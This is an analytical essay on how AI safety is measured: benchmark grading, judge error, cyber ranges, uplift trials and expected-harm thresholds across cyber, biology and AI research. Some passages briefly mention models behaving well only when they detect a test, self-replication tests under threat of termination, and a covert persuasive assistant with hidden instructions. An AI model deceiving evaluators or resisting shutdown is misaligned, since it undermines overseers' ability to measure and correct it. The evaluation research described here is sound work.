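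A scorer of technical answers has to check whether they are correct. In cybersecurity, the scorer can run the code. In biology, the scorer needs an expert or a harmless stand-in experiment, and a language model that doesn't know the right answer may give high scores to fluent writing. For some other hazards, neither correctness nor persuasiveness matters. A blunt sentence that encourages someone to self-harm can do damage without being well argued or containing any facts to check.

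Advice is a harder case because a false but convincing answer about a drug dose can hurt a user who trusts it. Accuracy and tone therefore both matter, but AILuminate's rule covers neither. Ghosh and colleagues told the human raters to ignore accuracy and check only for a disclaimer, so wrong medical advice passes if it includes one and correct advice fails if it doesn't. The rule has the advantage that raters can apply it consistently without medical training, but it measures caution more than safety.

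A simple count of unsafe answers can also make an incompetent system look safe. In a pilot study of questions that combined pictures with text, Ghosh and colleagues found that commercial systems gave unsafe answers in less than 1% of cases and open ones in up to 14%. Some of the open systems were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the request. A more capable version of the same system might understand the request and comply.

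### Separate criteria and fallible judges

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses many criteria instead of a single rule. Each of its 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, has its own criterion and a label that marks the behavior as beneficial or harmful. A language model judged 48,540 simulated conversations with ten chatbots. The chatbots avoided harmful behavior in 53.1% of evaluations overall but in only 16.3% of those on learning and skill development, a weakness that the overall average alone would not have shown.

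The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. An average like this can still hide categories where the judge does much worse. Using separate criteria also leaves open how much each one should count, and the chatbots' rankings changed with the weights.

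Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless answers. They argue that this bias affects the grades much less than the raw scores, because the judge makes the same mistakes with the reference system. But an error that adds to both systems' violation rates does not cancel when one rate is divided by the other.

Suppose 2% of the reference system's answers and 4% of a chatbot's are truly violating. The chatbot's violation rate is twice the reference's, so it deserves a Fair. If the judge catches 95% of violations but also flags 10% of harmless answers, the reference's measured rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.7%, and the chatbot's is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.4%. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.15, and the chatbot gets a Good. If the judge flagged only 1% of harmless answers, the ratio would be about 1.65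 and the grade would be Fair.

These error rates are invented, but they show that the same behavior can earn different grades in two categories if the judge is less accurate in one of them. Accuracy seems likely to vary between categories. MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to label answers about self-harm because they can recognize unacceptable ones that an ordinary rater may miss. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the margin of error for a single result can span several grades.

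### What a realistic test needs

For AILuminate, test realism mainly means that the prompts resemble what people would type. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts. MLCommons did not use prompts from real users, mostly for privacy reasons. Its own checklist of possible flaws lists three remedies for prompts that fail to reflect the variety of real use, and MLCommons reports adopting none of them.

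Realistic prompts are useful for testing defamation risk, because the text itself can do the harm. They are less useful for biological weapons, where a realistic test needs a physical laboratory, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. The users imitated in AILuminate's prompts also fit some hazards better than others. A naive user in distress is realistic for self-harm, but someone trying to build a weapon may be far more persistent than any of the imitated users.

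Cyber tests need active defenders, which AISI's first range lacked. Liu and colleagues have expanded their tests of autonomous attacks to 32 environments, and say that a good evaluation should examine how a model adapts to defensive countermeasures. To assess how much a model helps human attackers, they use simpler hacking challenges, which they say measure "uplift". But the model attempts these challenges alone and, like AISI's ranges, they have no control group.

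A realistic test for manipulation or emotional dependence might take weeks of contact with the same person. MLCommons excludes hazards that arise only through repeated interaction. ImpactBench uses conversations of several turns, but its users are simulated, so it can't measure whether a person's habits and friendships deteriorate over months. Liu and colleagues had language models try to persuade other language models. This costs little and puts nobody at risk, but a model's stated opinion may shift more or less easily than a person's, and a model has no vote or savings that persuasion could affect.

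Testing for deception requires a test that the model does not recognize as one, because the model may behave well only when tested. More detail can make a test more convincing, but not if the situation is implausible. One of the new self-replication tests puts models under constant threat of termination, which may bring out dangerous behavior but may also make the test look staged to a capable model.

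### The case for one scale

Without a common scale, companies can choose whichever tests they like. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. The results were so narrow and inconsistent that outsiders could hardly compare two models. MLCommons wants "a single measure that all systems can be tested against", and an overall grade that helps a nontechnical manager decide whether to buy a chatbot.

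Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites the Good and Very Good grades of several leading models as evidence that models perform well on safety tests under normal conditions. It adds that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

Cost is another reason. One official test would take 36,000 ratings if three people rated each answer, as they did for the judge's training data. Ghosh and colleagues also consider human judgments hard to repeat, while an automated judge can apply the same standard to each new model. An eight-week laboratory trial for every release would be even slower, and the developer might have replaced the model before the results came out.

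Another advantage of a relative scale is that the reference rate should fall as small open models improve, so a chatbot will have to improve as well to keep its grade.

MLCommons can keep most of these benefits while reporting each category separately, as it already does below the overall grade. In the earlier example, a buyer who read the category grades would find the Poor for weapons below the overall Very Good. A school could pay more attention to self-harm and sexual content, and a bank to fraud and privacy. MLCommons could also correct the leniency on weapons by grading that category against a fixed rate instead of the reference system, without changing the prompts or the judge.

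Category grades based on a count of violating answers don't show whether, for example, an answer about weapons would have worked. Someone has to read the answers to find out. ImpactBench lets readers trace a score back to the conversations behind it, but MLCommons releases only the final grade report from an official test, because developers could otherwise train their models on the prompts.

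## Expected harm as a common unit for cyber, biology and AI research

A benchmark grade reflects how often a model gives bad answers, not how much harm those answers would do. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola and colleagues instead propose expected harm as the common measure for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and try to derive from it thresholds that every company could adopt. They use a different criterion for automated AI research.

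### Floors for every company

Each company wrote its own thresholds, often with little justification, and many check them with private tests. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whose threshold is stricter. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom. A company with a weak threshold can claim to match its rivals' safety commitments while releasing models sooner, which puts pressure on the rivals to weaken their own thresholds.

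Their remedy is a common minimum threshold in each domain at which every company must strengthen its safeguards, and one procedure for measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. Outside evaluators could partly check such a minimum today, but nobody could enforce it, since even California's law requires a developer only to follow its own framework.

"Common" here means common to all companies. The domains can also share a floor only if the same calculation works in each.

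For each harm pathway, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year with and without AI, and subtract:

added harm = (attempts × chance × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

They add up the results for all pathways and multiply by a factor for how openly the company releases the model. Public access over the internet counts as 1. Releasing the weights for anyone to download counts as 2, because users can then copy the model and remove its safety features. Access for vetted customers counts as from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

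### The six-step method

The calculation follows a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of passing each step and the harm from a success.
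3. Estimate these numbers without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change at each level of the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

In step five, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve one particular hacking task but nothing harder. The experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. In step six, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible totals.

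Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. To check step three, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. Murray and colleagues think the method would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labor market disruption.

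Step five is the most expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round expert panel typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts to take part in their companion study of cyberattacks. Nine did, and they covered one of the nine scenarios, leaving the rest to language models. Where both made estimates, the experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times higher than the models'.

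Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and calculated single figures rather than ranges, using no expert panel or simulation. Their cyber result therefore illustrates the method rather than fully applying it.

### The cyber calculation

The baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world, and on global spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI were only $16.6 billion in 2024, but many victims never report the crime.

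Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimate how much harm Mythos Preview would add to each if the public could use it. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that the model would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the additional attempts would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

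| Attacks | Baseline per year | Added by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Unknown flaws in hardened systems, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
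| Critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The low-skill attacks in the first two rows account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the added harm. Only the third row depends on a test of the model. Its 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview's 6 completed runs out of 10 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A different score changes the total surprisingly little:

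| Completed runs on The Last Ones | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |
| 10 of 10 (same formula, perfect score) | $79.9 billion |

About $50 billion of the added harm would remain even if the model never completed the cyber range, which is supposed to be the key risk indicator.

### What rests on guesses

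Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every input is a guess, apart from the $500 billion and the range score. They chose the numbers for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from low-skill attacks is an assumption rather than a finding. They had no sources for the release factors, and chose the number of extra attempts and most of the success rates themselves.

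Some choices in the calculation make the total too low. Under the general formula, a model that raises criminals' success rate should increase the harm from all attacks. The actual calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so criminals who were already active gain nothing from the model. If those criminals reached the same success rates as the newcomers in the first three rows, the added harm from phishing would rise from $19.2 billion to $35.2 billion, and the total would rise to about $164 billion.

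Other choices make the estimate too high. A 60% success rate on a cyber range without active defenders probably overstates success against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also calculate a rate of 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of each step, taken from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. They don't resolve the sevenfold difference between the two rates. Using 8.4% would reduce the figure in the third row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

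They also assume that AI gives defenders no help. This matters most for phishing and other common attacks, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

Anterola and colleagues firmly claim only that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. With a true baseline of only $100 billion, the estimate would still be $13.6 billion. But they vary their assumptions one at a time. A $100 billion baseline, complete protection against the low-skill attacks and the 8.4% success rate would together reduce the total to about $0.55 billion. That combination is unlikely, so the claim is probably right, though less secure than it looks.

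Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examine the underlying method in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is a co-author, so this is partly self-criticism. They object, among other things, that most risk models treat uncertain quantities as independent when they are not. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

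Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing a step if it is good at it and a 10% chance if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. If its abilities at two steps are unrelated, the expected chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If a model that is good at one is always good at the other, the chance is (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 2 = 41%. Assuming independence in the second case would understate the danger by more than a third.

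Jackson and colleagues also point out that any set of scenarios is incomplete, so these models may give only a lower bound on the risk. For example, Anterola and colleagues have no separate pathway for worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models that pathway separately. In its model, the main bottleneck is finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. Models that may give only a lower bound are better suited to comparing safeguards than to setting thresholds, for which a worst case is more useful.

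The figure from Anterola and colleagues is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They call it an upper bound because it ignores defensive AI, but it also omits some pathways to harm and assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from AI.

### An annual total and a single incident

The $1 billion reference comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting customers would leave $0.32 billion of added harm a year, well below the reference. They present this as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any company's vetting works this well.

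The comparison with California's figure is only rough. The law counts property damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. Its baseline also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them. Only the attacks in the last row of the table average more than $1 billion each. The model adds about $10 million a year in that row, equivalent to one extra successful attack about every 380 years. Almost all the rest comes from incidents far too small to meet California's definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only to indicate an order of magnitude.

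As an annual limit, $1 billion is also very strict. It is 0.2% of the baseline, and nobody could detect such a small rise in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten. Lukosiute and colleagues ask whether companies should act when AI increases cybercrime by 10%, by 100%, or by some other amount. The $67.9 billion is an increase of 13.6%, which is above the 10% cut-off but far below 100%.

A limit on single incidents directs attention to different attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarizes a report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. A company could easily overlook an event this rare if it watched only the annual total. But watching only for single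 catastrophes would mean overlooking almost all of the $67.9 billion.

### A trigger without dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a floor for cyber that would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack on The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens. Every model would run with the same testing software, and the evaluators would fix the number of runs in advance. The floor contains no dollar figure and would not determine whether the company could release the model.

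They chose this point because no model had completed the range before 2026, and they regard the first completion as the start of a new level of ability. That reasoning is the same whether the added harm is $7 billion or $70 billion. With a yes-or-no rule, they also don't have to defend a particular success rate, such as 5%. In April 2026, the floor would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold.

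The rule is easy to check but has a statistical flaw. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single completion meets this requirement regardless of the number of runs, so the requirement adds nothing. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would reach the floor in 40% of tests with ten runs and in 92% of tests with fifty. The floor therefore needs a stated number of runs, which the paper does not specify.

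The yes-or-no rule doesn't avoid choosing a level either, because whoever picks the range also picks how hard it is. GPT-5.5 could complete The Last Ones, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the harder Zero Energy range. Anterola and colleagues plan higher floors for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for those that break into hardened targets. Now that the leading models reliably complete Zero Energy, those higher floors are more relevant than the first.

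The harm calculation also gives the trigger little support. By the paper's figures, a model with no completions already adds $49.9 billion in expected harm, and going to two completions in ten adds another $6 billion. If safeguards were due when expected harm reached a limit anywhere near $1 billion, companies would have had to act long before the first completion.

### Where the method stalls in biology

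For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. They keep the same formula but give no numbers for attempts, the chance of success, or casualties.

The first obstacle is that there is no record of attacks from which to measure any of the three terms in the formula. Experts can still estimate them, but there is no data to test whose estimates are right.

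Numerical estimates are still possible. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Luca Righetti's use of historical studies, expert judgment and forecasting to turn capability test results into estimates of the probability and damage of bioterrorism. One of his hypothetical cases, as Murray and colleagues describe it, is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. Anterola and colleagues could have published illustrative guesses for biology, as they did for cyber. Leaving them out was reasonable, because the cyber guesses at least have to add up to an estimated total.

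The second obstacle is that biology lacks a test that covers the whole pathway, still distinguishes between strong models and has been validated by several groups. Even Anthropic's expert trials fall short, because outsiders can't repeat them. The Last Ones, a cyber test, comes much closer to meeting these criteria.

The third is the structure of the pathway. An attacker has to complete every stage, but acquisition and delivery may each have several routes, only one of which has to work. Suppose there are two independent means of delivery, each with a 5% chance of working, and a model doubles the chance for one of them. The overall chance of delivery would double if that were the only route, but with both it rises from 9.75% to 14.5%, a factor of about 1.5. A second route makes an attack more likely to succeed but makes the proportional increase from the model smaller. Experts disagree about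 how many real alternatives exist, and the answer may depend on the attacker.

A simulation that combines experts' estimates of a model's effect on each stage of an attack could decide whether the model reaches the floor that Anterola and colleagues have in mind for biology. The floor would apply if the chance of a successful attack rose by more than a set ratio, such as a doubling, in at least a tenth of the simulated results. The gains would have to come mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery, because those stages still stop most attackers.

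The rule is cautious, since wide disagreement among experts makes it more likely that a tenth of the results will show a doubling. But it uses a ratio instead of expected harm, so a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion would count the same as a rise from 1% to 2%, though the second would add ten million times as many expected casualties.

Anterola and colleagues also have mass-casualty attacks in mind, so a model that helps with attacks that kill a few hundred people might fall below their floor, even though California's definition would cover it.

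The paper quotes Anthropic's policy as it stood in April 2026. Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, so the paper's comparison of that threshold with OpenAI's Critical level is out of date. The proposed floor corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, whose wording has changed little.

### Five times faster for three months

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a rule that the companies' existing thresholds imply. They don't try to calculate harm, because automated research has no precedent and could make many other risks worse.

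OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which Anterola and colleagues take to mean three. Anthropic's requires twice the normal pace for a year. Both amount to one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year and (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year. Google DeepMind's threshold requires only that progress accelerate substantially, which is compatible with either. Anterola and colleagues adopt five times the trend for at least three months because a company would reach that rate later than it would reach twice the trend, and should therefore find it easier to accept as a minimum.

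The two rules are equivalent only at that point. A company that moved at three times the normal pace for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what either rule requires, without reaching the common floor.

To measure the pace of progress, Anterola and colleagues use an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They apply Anthropic's own version of the index to Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so Anthropic's models were gaining 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they had gained 16.4 points a year. The pace therefore rose about 2.7-fold, well short of fivefold.

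This makes the common floor far less demanding than Anthropic's own threshold. The common floor would never apply at the doubled pace METR estimated in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. It would still set a minimum for a company without its own threshold, but it would not give an early warning. A model can help with research only after it exists, so the increase in scores before then reflects the work of its predecessors.

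A company could also stay below the floor by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 91 days later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 1.6. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, which auditors might have to establish.

The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is a concern whatever its cause. That is a good reason to monitor the pace, but it turns a threshold for automated research into a threshold for speed. Anthropic's July revision also moved its threshold toward measuring speed by adding a comparison with past rates.

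### What the domains share

| Domain | Unit of harm | Has the paper estimated the harm? | Proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Dollars per year | Yes, mostly from guesses | Any completion of The Last Ones at a fixed budget |
| Biology | Casualties per year | No | For example, a doubled chance of success; not yet usable |
| AI research | None | No | Progress five times faster than trend for three months |

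None of the three floors is an amount of expected harm. Cyber and biology use the same formula with different units, cut-offs and tests, and AI research doesn't use that formula. Anterola and colleagues make more progress on their original aim of making companies comparable within each domain. For example, two companies that ran their models on The Last Ones under the same conditions could at least agree on whether each had reached the cyber floor.

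The paper therefore can't yet show whether a company accepts more risk in one domain than in another, which is the main benefit Koessler and colleagues expect from a common unit. A rough conversion allows such a comparison, but the result is fragile because it depends on the dollar value assigned to a casualty. At the $20 million per person killed or seriously injured that California's two cut-offs imply, $67.9 billion a year corresponds to about 3,400 casualties. If one attacker a year tried to release a pathogen that would kill a million people, a model would do equal expected harm by raising the chance of success by 0.34 percentage points. At the $100 million per person implied by one reading of OpenAI's figures, an increase of 0.07 points would be enough.

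Companies may not need a single number to compare risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that, under general standards of risk management, values for different risks should be on comparable scales but need not be reduced to one figure. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the options in the same order. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage from cybercrime but both show that vetting customers would prevent more of it than filtering their requests. A company could act on that ranking without knowing whether the added harm was $18 billion or $164 billion.

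## Proposals for deriving a threshold from the harm pathway

Although Anterola and colleagues' floors differ by domain, a company can still accept the same amount of risk in every domain and derive a separate capability threshold for each harm from that limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the risk limit first. They distinguish a risk threshold, the most risk that a company or society will accept, from a capability threshold, which only indicates that a model may exceed the risk threshold. For example, a company could require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company would then map the pathway to that harm and estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed the risk threshold.

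American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without fully determining it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also warn that a company required to stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

### One tolerance with different indicators

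The argument for a uniform limit is that a death is equally bad whatever causes it. If a company accepts 1,000 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks but only 10 from pathogens, it should be able to explain why. The company can still use different indicators for each risk, such as results from a simulated network for hacking and from a laboratory trial for viruses, because either test is of little or no use for assessing the other risk.

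SaferAI's review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for companies to state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and lets them use the same tolerance across domains. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that level or notice when it rises. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this part of the review, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The review graded companies' written frameworks as of December 2025, not their practices, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

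One objection to a uniform tolerance is that some harms are irreversible. Suppose cyberattacks on hospitals kill 1,000 people every year, while a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, but hospitals can learn from each attack, whereas a society might never recover from the pathogen. This is a good reason for a stricter limit on very large events, but not for a different limit in each domain. A company could cap both expected deaths and the chance of any event that kills more than a million people, and use the same two caps in every domain.

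Koessler and colleagues note that some rules also treat a risk as acceptable if the people affected have consented to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice has chosen to take some risk, unlike someone who catches an engineered virus. Other rules protect vulnerable people more strictly. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. This distinction also depends on who bears the risk rather than on the technology, so a company could set a lower tolerance for children or bystanders in every domain.

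Harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars are a more serious problem. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents on 13 types of harm, including psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe). Each type has the same five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, but the shared labels don't establish that a catastrophic epistemic harm is as bad as a catastrophic physical one. The scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events. A uniform tolerance therefore works for deaths, and for money if someone sets an exchange rate between the two, but manipulation needs its own limit.

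A uniform limit also doesn't guarantee sensible spending. Suppose a company is below its limit in both biology and cyber, and another $10 million would prevent 50 expected deaths in biology or 5 in cyber. The limit gives the company no reason to spend the money in either area. A rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" would give it one. British nuclear rules allow for both a limit and this requirement, because they treat a risk of death as broadly acceptable only below one in a million a year, a hundredth of the level they treat as unacceptable.

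### A procedure in seven steps

The following procedure, which is not a published standard, combines Koessler and colleagues' approach with lessons from the uplift trials and cyber ranges.

1. Describe the pathway from the model's output or action to the harm.
2. Find the binding stage.
3. Name the actor and the counterfactual baseline.
4. Choose a unit of harm and a time window.
5. Pick an indicator that measures the model's effect on the binding stage.
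6. Set a trigger, and decide in advance how to treat uncertainty.
7. Choose safeguards that act on the same stage.

The earlier three-step weapon example, with chances of 0.8 for planning, 0.1 for building and 0.05 for delivery, shows how a company can derive a trigger from the amount of harm it tolerates. Suppose there is one attempt a year, a success kills a million people, and the company tolerates 500 additional expected deaths a year. The model may then raise the overall chance of success by at most 0.0005.

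Delivery is the binding stage here, but Anterola and colleagues found no specific test for it. The company might therefore measure the next-hardest stage, building, and leave delivery to expert judgment. If the model affects only building, it would reach the limit by raising that stage's chance of success from 10% to 11.25%, because 0.8 × 0.0125 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

No realistic trial could detect such a small change. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 9,500 people in each group, whereas Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 in total. A trigger set at a doubling would be much easier to test, but the model could add almost 4,000 expected deaths a year before the company had to act. A company that uses a doubling as its warning sign should therefore check how much expected harm it is agreeing to tolerate.

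The treatment of uncertainty can also decide whether a threshold is met. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for the models' effect on success at a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A company that required safeguards whenever it could not rule out a doubling would require them here, while a company that waited until the whole interval was above 1 would not. The first rule is safer, but it would also require safeguards for harmless models whenever a trial was small.

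The last step can also have a number. SaferAI's review recommends pairing each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If a model would double the chance of building the weapon, and so add 4,000 expected deaths, the safeguards would have to remove seven-eighths of that added risk to bring it down to 500.

Applying the same tolerance to fraud requires converting deaths into money. At the $20 million per casualty that California's cut-offs imply, 500 deaths correspond to $10 billion. In Anterola and colleagues' expected-harm calculation, 12% of the additional phishing attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000. A model would therefore reach the limit by adding about 8.3 million attempts a year, roughly 10% of the present total. Most of these inputs are guesses, but the example shows that one tolerance can lead to a laboratory measure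 for pathogens and a count of attempts for fraud.

The table applies the rest of the procedure to four harms. Entries marked with a dagger (†) are only illustrations. The others come from the trials, thresholds and proposals of Hong and colleagues, Anterola and colleagues, and Anthropic.

| Step | Pathogen | Mass fraud | Manipulation | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding stage | Acquisition, formulation and delivery | The labor that each attempt takes† | Getting people into persuasive conversations† | Unknown† |
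| Actor and baseline | Novices; the internet without language models | Existing criminals; their tools without generative AI† | The operator of a popular chatbot; the same chatbot without hidden instructions† | The developer; progress without significant help from AI |
| Unit and window | Casualties per year | Dollars lost per year | Changed votes per election† | Years of normal progress per year |
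| Indicator | Success in laboratory trials, plus expert estimates for delivery† | Attempts per criminal and success per attempt† | Shift in opinion times the share of users reached† | Pace of progress and the share of research that AI does |
| Trigger | Chance of success doubles in at least a tenth of simulated results | Attempts rise by 10%† | None yet† | Twice the normal pace |
| Safeguards | Filters on help with the physical stages; vetted access for scientists† | Limits on accounts; warnings to banks and phone companies† | Outside audits for hidden instructions† | Central logs and monitoring of AI agents |

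The fraud indicator counts criminals' messages, so it requires data from after a model's release. Even with that data, a developer would struggle to tell whether its own model or a rival's had caused a rise. Before release, the developer could measure how much time the model saves per message and use that to predict the number of attempts.

For manipulation, the procedure stalls at choosing a unit of harm. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant rarely had an opening to raise its subject, so reaching people seems to be the limiting stage. A company could monitor how many people a persuasive chatbot reaches and how much it changes their views, but it can't derive a threshold from these figures until someone decides how many changed votes are too many and whether to count votes changed by honest argument.

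For AI research, the pace of progress is a late indicator because it measures the end of the process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three others: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The second is especially useful because it also measures the safeguards. If AI did twice as much of the research but people could still check and stop its work, the danger would be smaller than if oversight had weakened too.

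### One hazard scale for every model

Some proposals would set a common scale first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, an unsigned American proposal from November, calls for government agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would be patterned on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Agencies would publish the levels within six months, after testing them against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

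Each existing scale covers one kind of hazard. Biosafety levels, for example, depend on factors such as how an organism spreads and how severe a disease it causes, which laboratories can compare across organisms. An AI model may be highly capable at hacking but much less useful for laboratory work. The proposal doesn't specify whether such a model would receive one overall level or a separate level for each hazard.

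Whether to use one danger level or several may depend on the safeguard. A thief who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so it makes sense to base security on the most dangerous one. A filter on questions about viruses doesn't stop hacking, so filters should have a separate level for each danger. The agencies could also define each level by the same amount of expected harm and let specialists choose the tests. The proposal gives them some room to do this, since security, energy and health agencies would contribute their own expertise.

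Six months is probably too short. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a different federal framework for relying on measurements that did not exist. It found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. The framework left a government center to develop the methods later with the companies it would measure. Testing the levels against real incidents would help in cyber, but there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to do the same in biology.

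Congress may create an AI regulator before the measurements needed to set thresholds exist. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The regulator would still need to decide what "dangerous" means for each harm.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

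Another common scale measures the model rather than the hazard. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the model's average loss per token. A loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about one half.

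Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

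A general limit has no harm pathway, which is partly a strength. A threshold for pathogens can't detect a danger nobody has thought of. In SaferAI's review, most companies scored near zero on their plans for finding unknown risks. If better prediction tends to bring surprising abilities, a general limit might catch some that every specific threshold misses.

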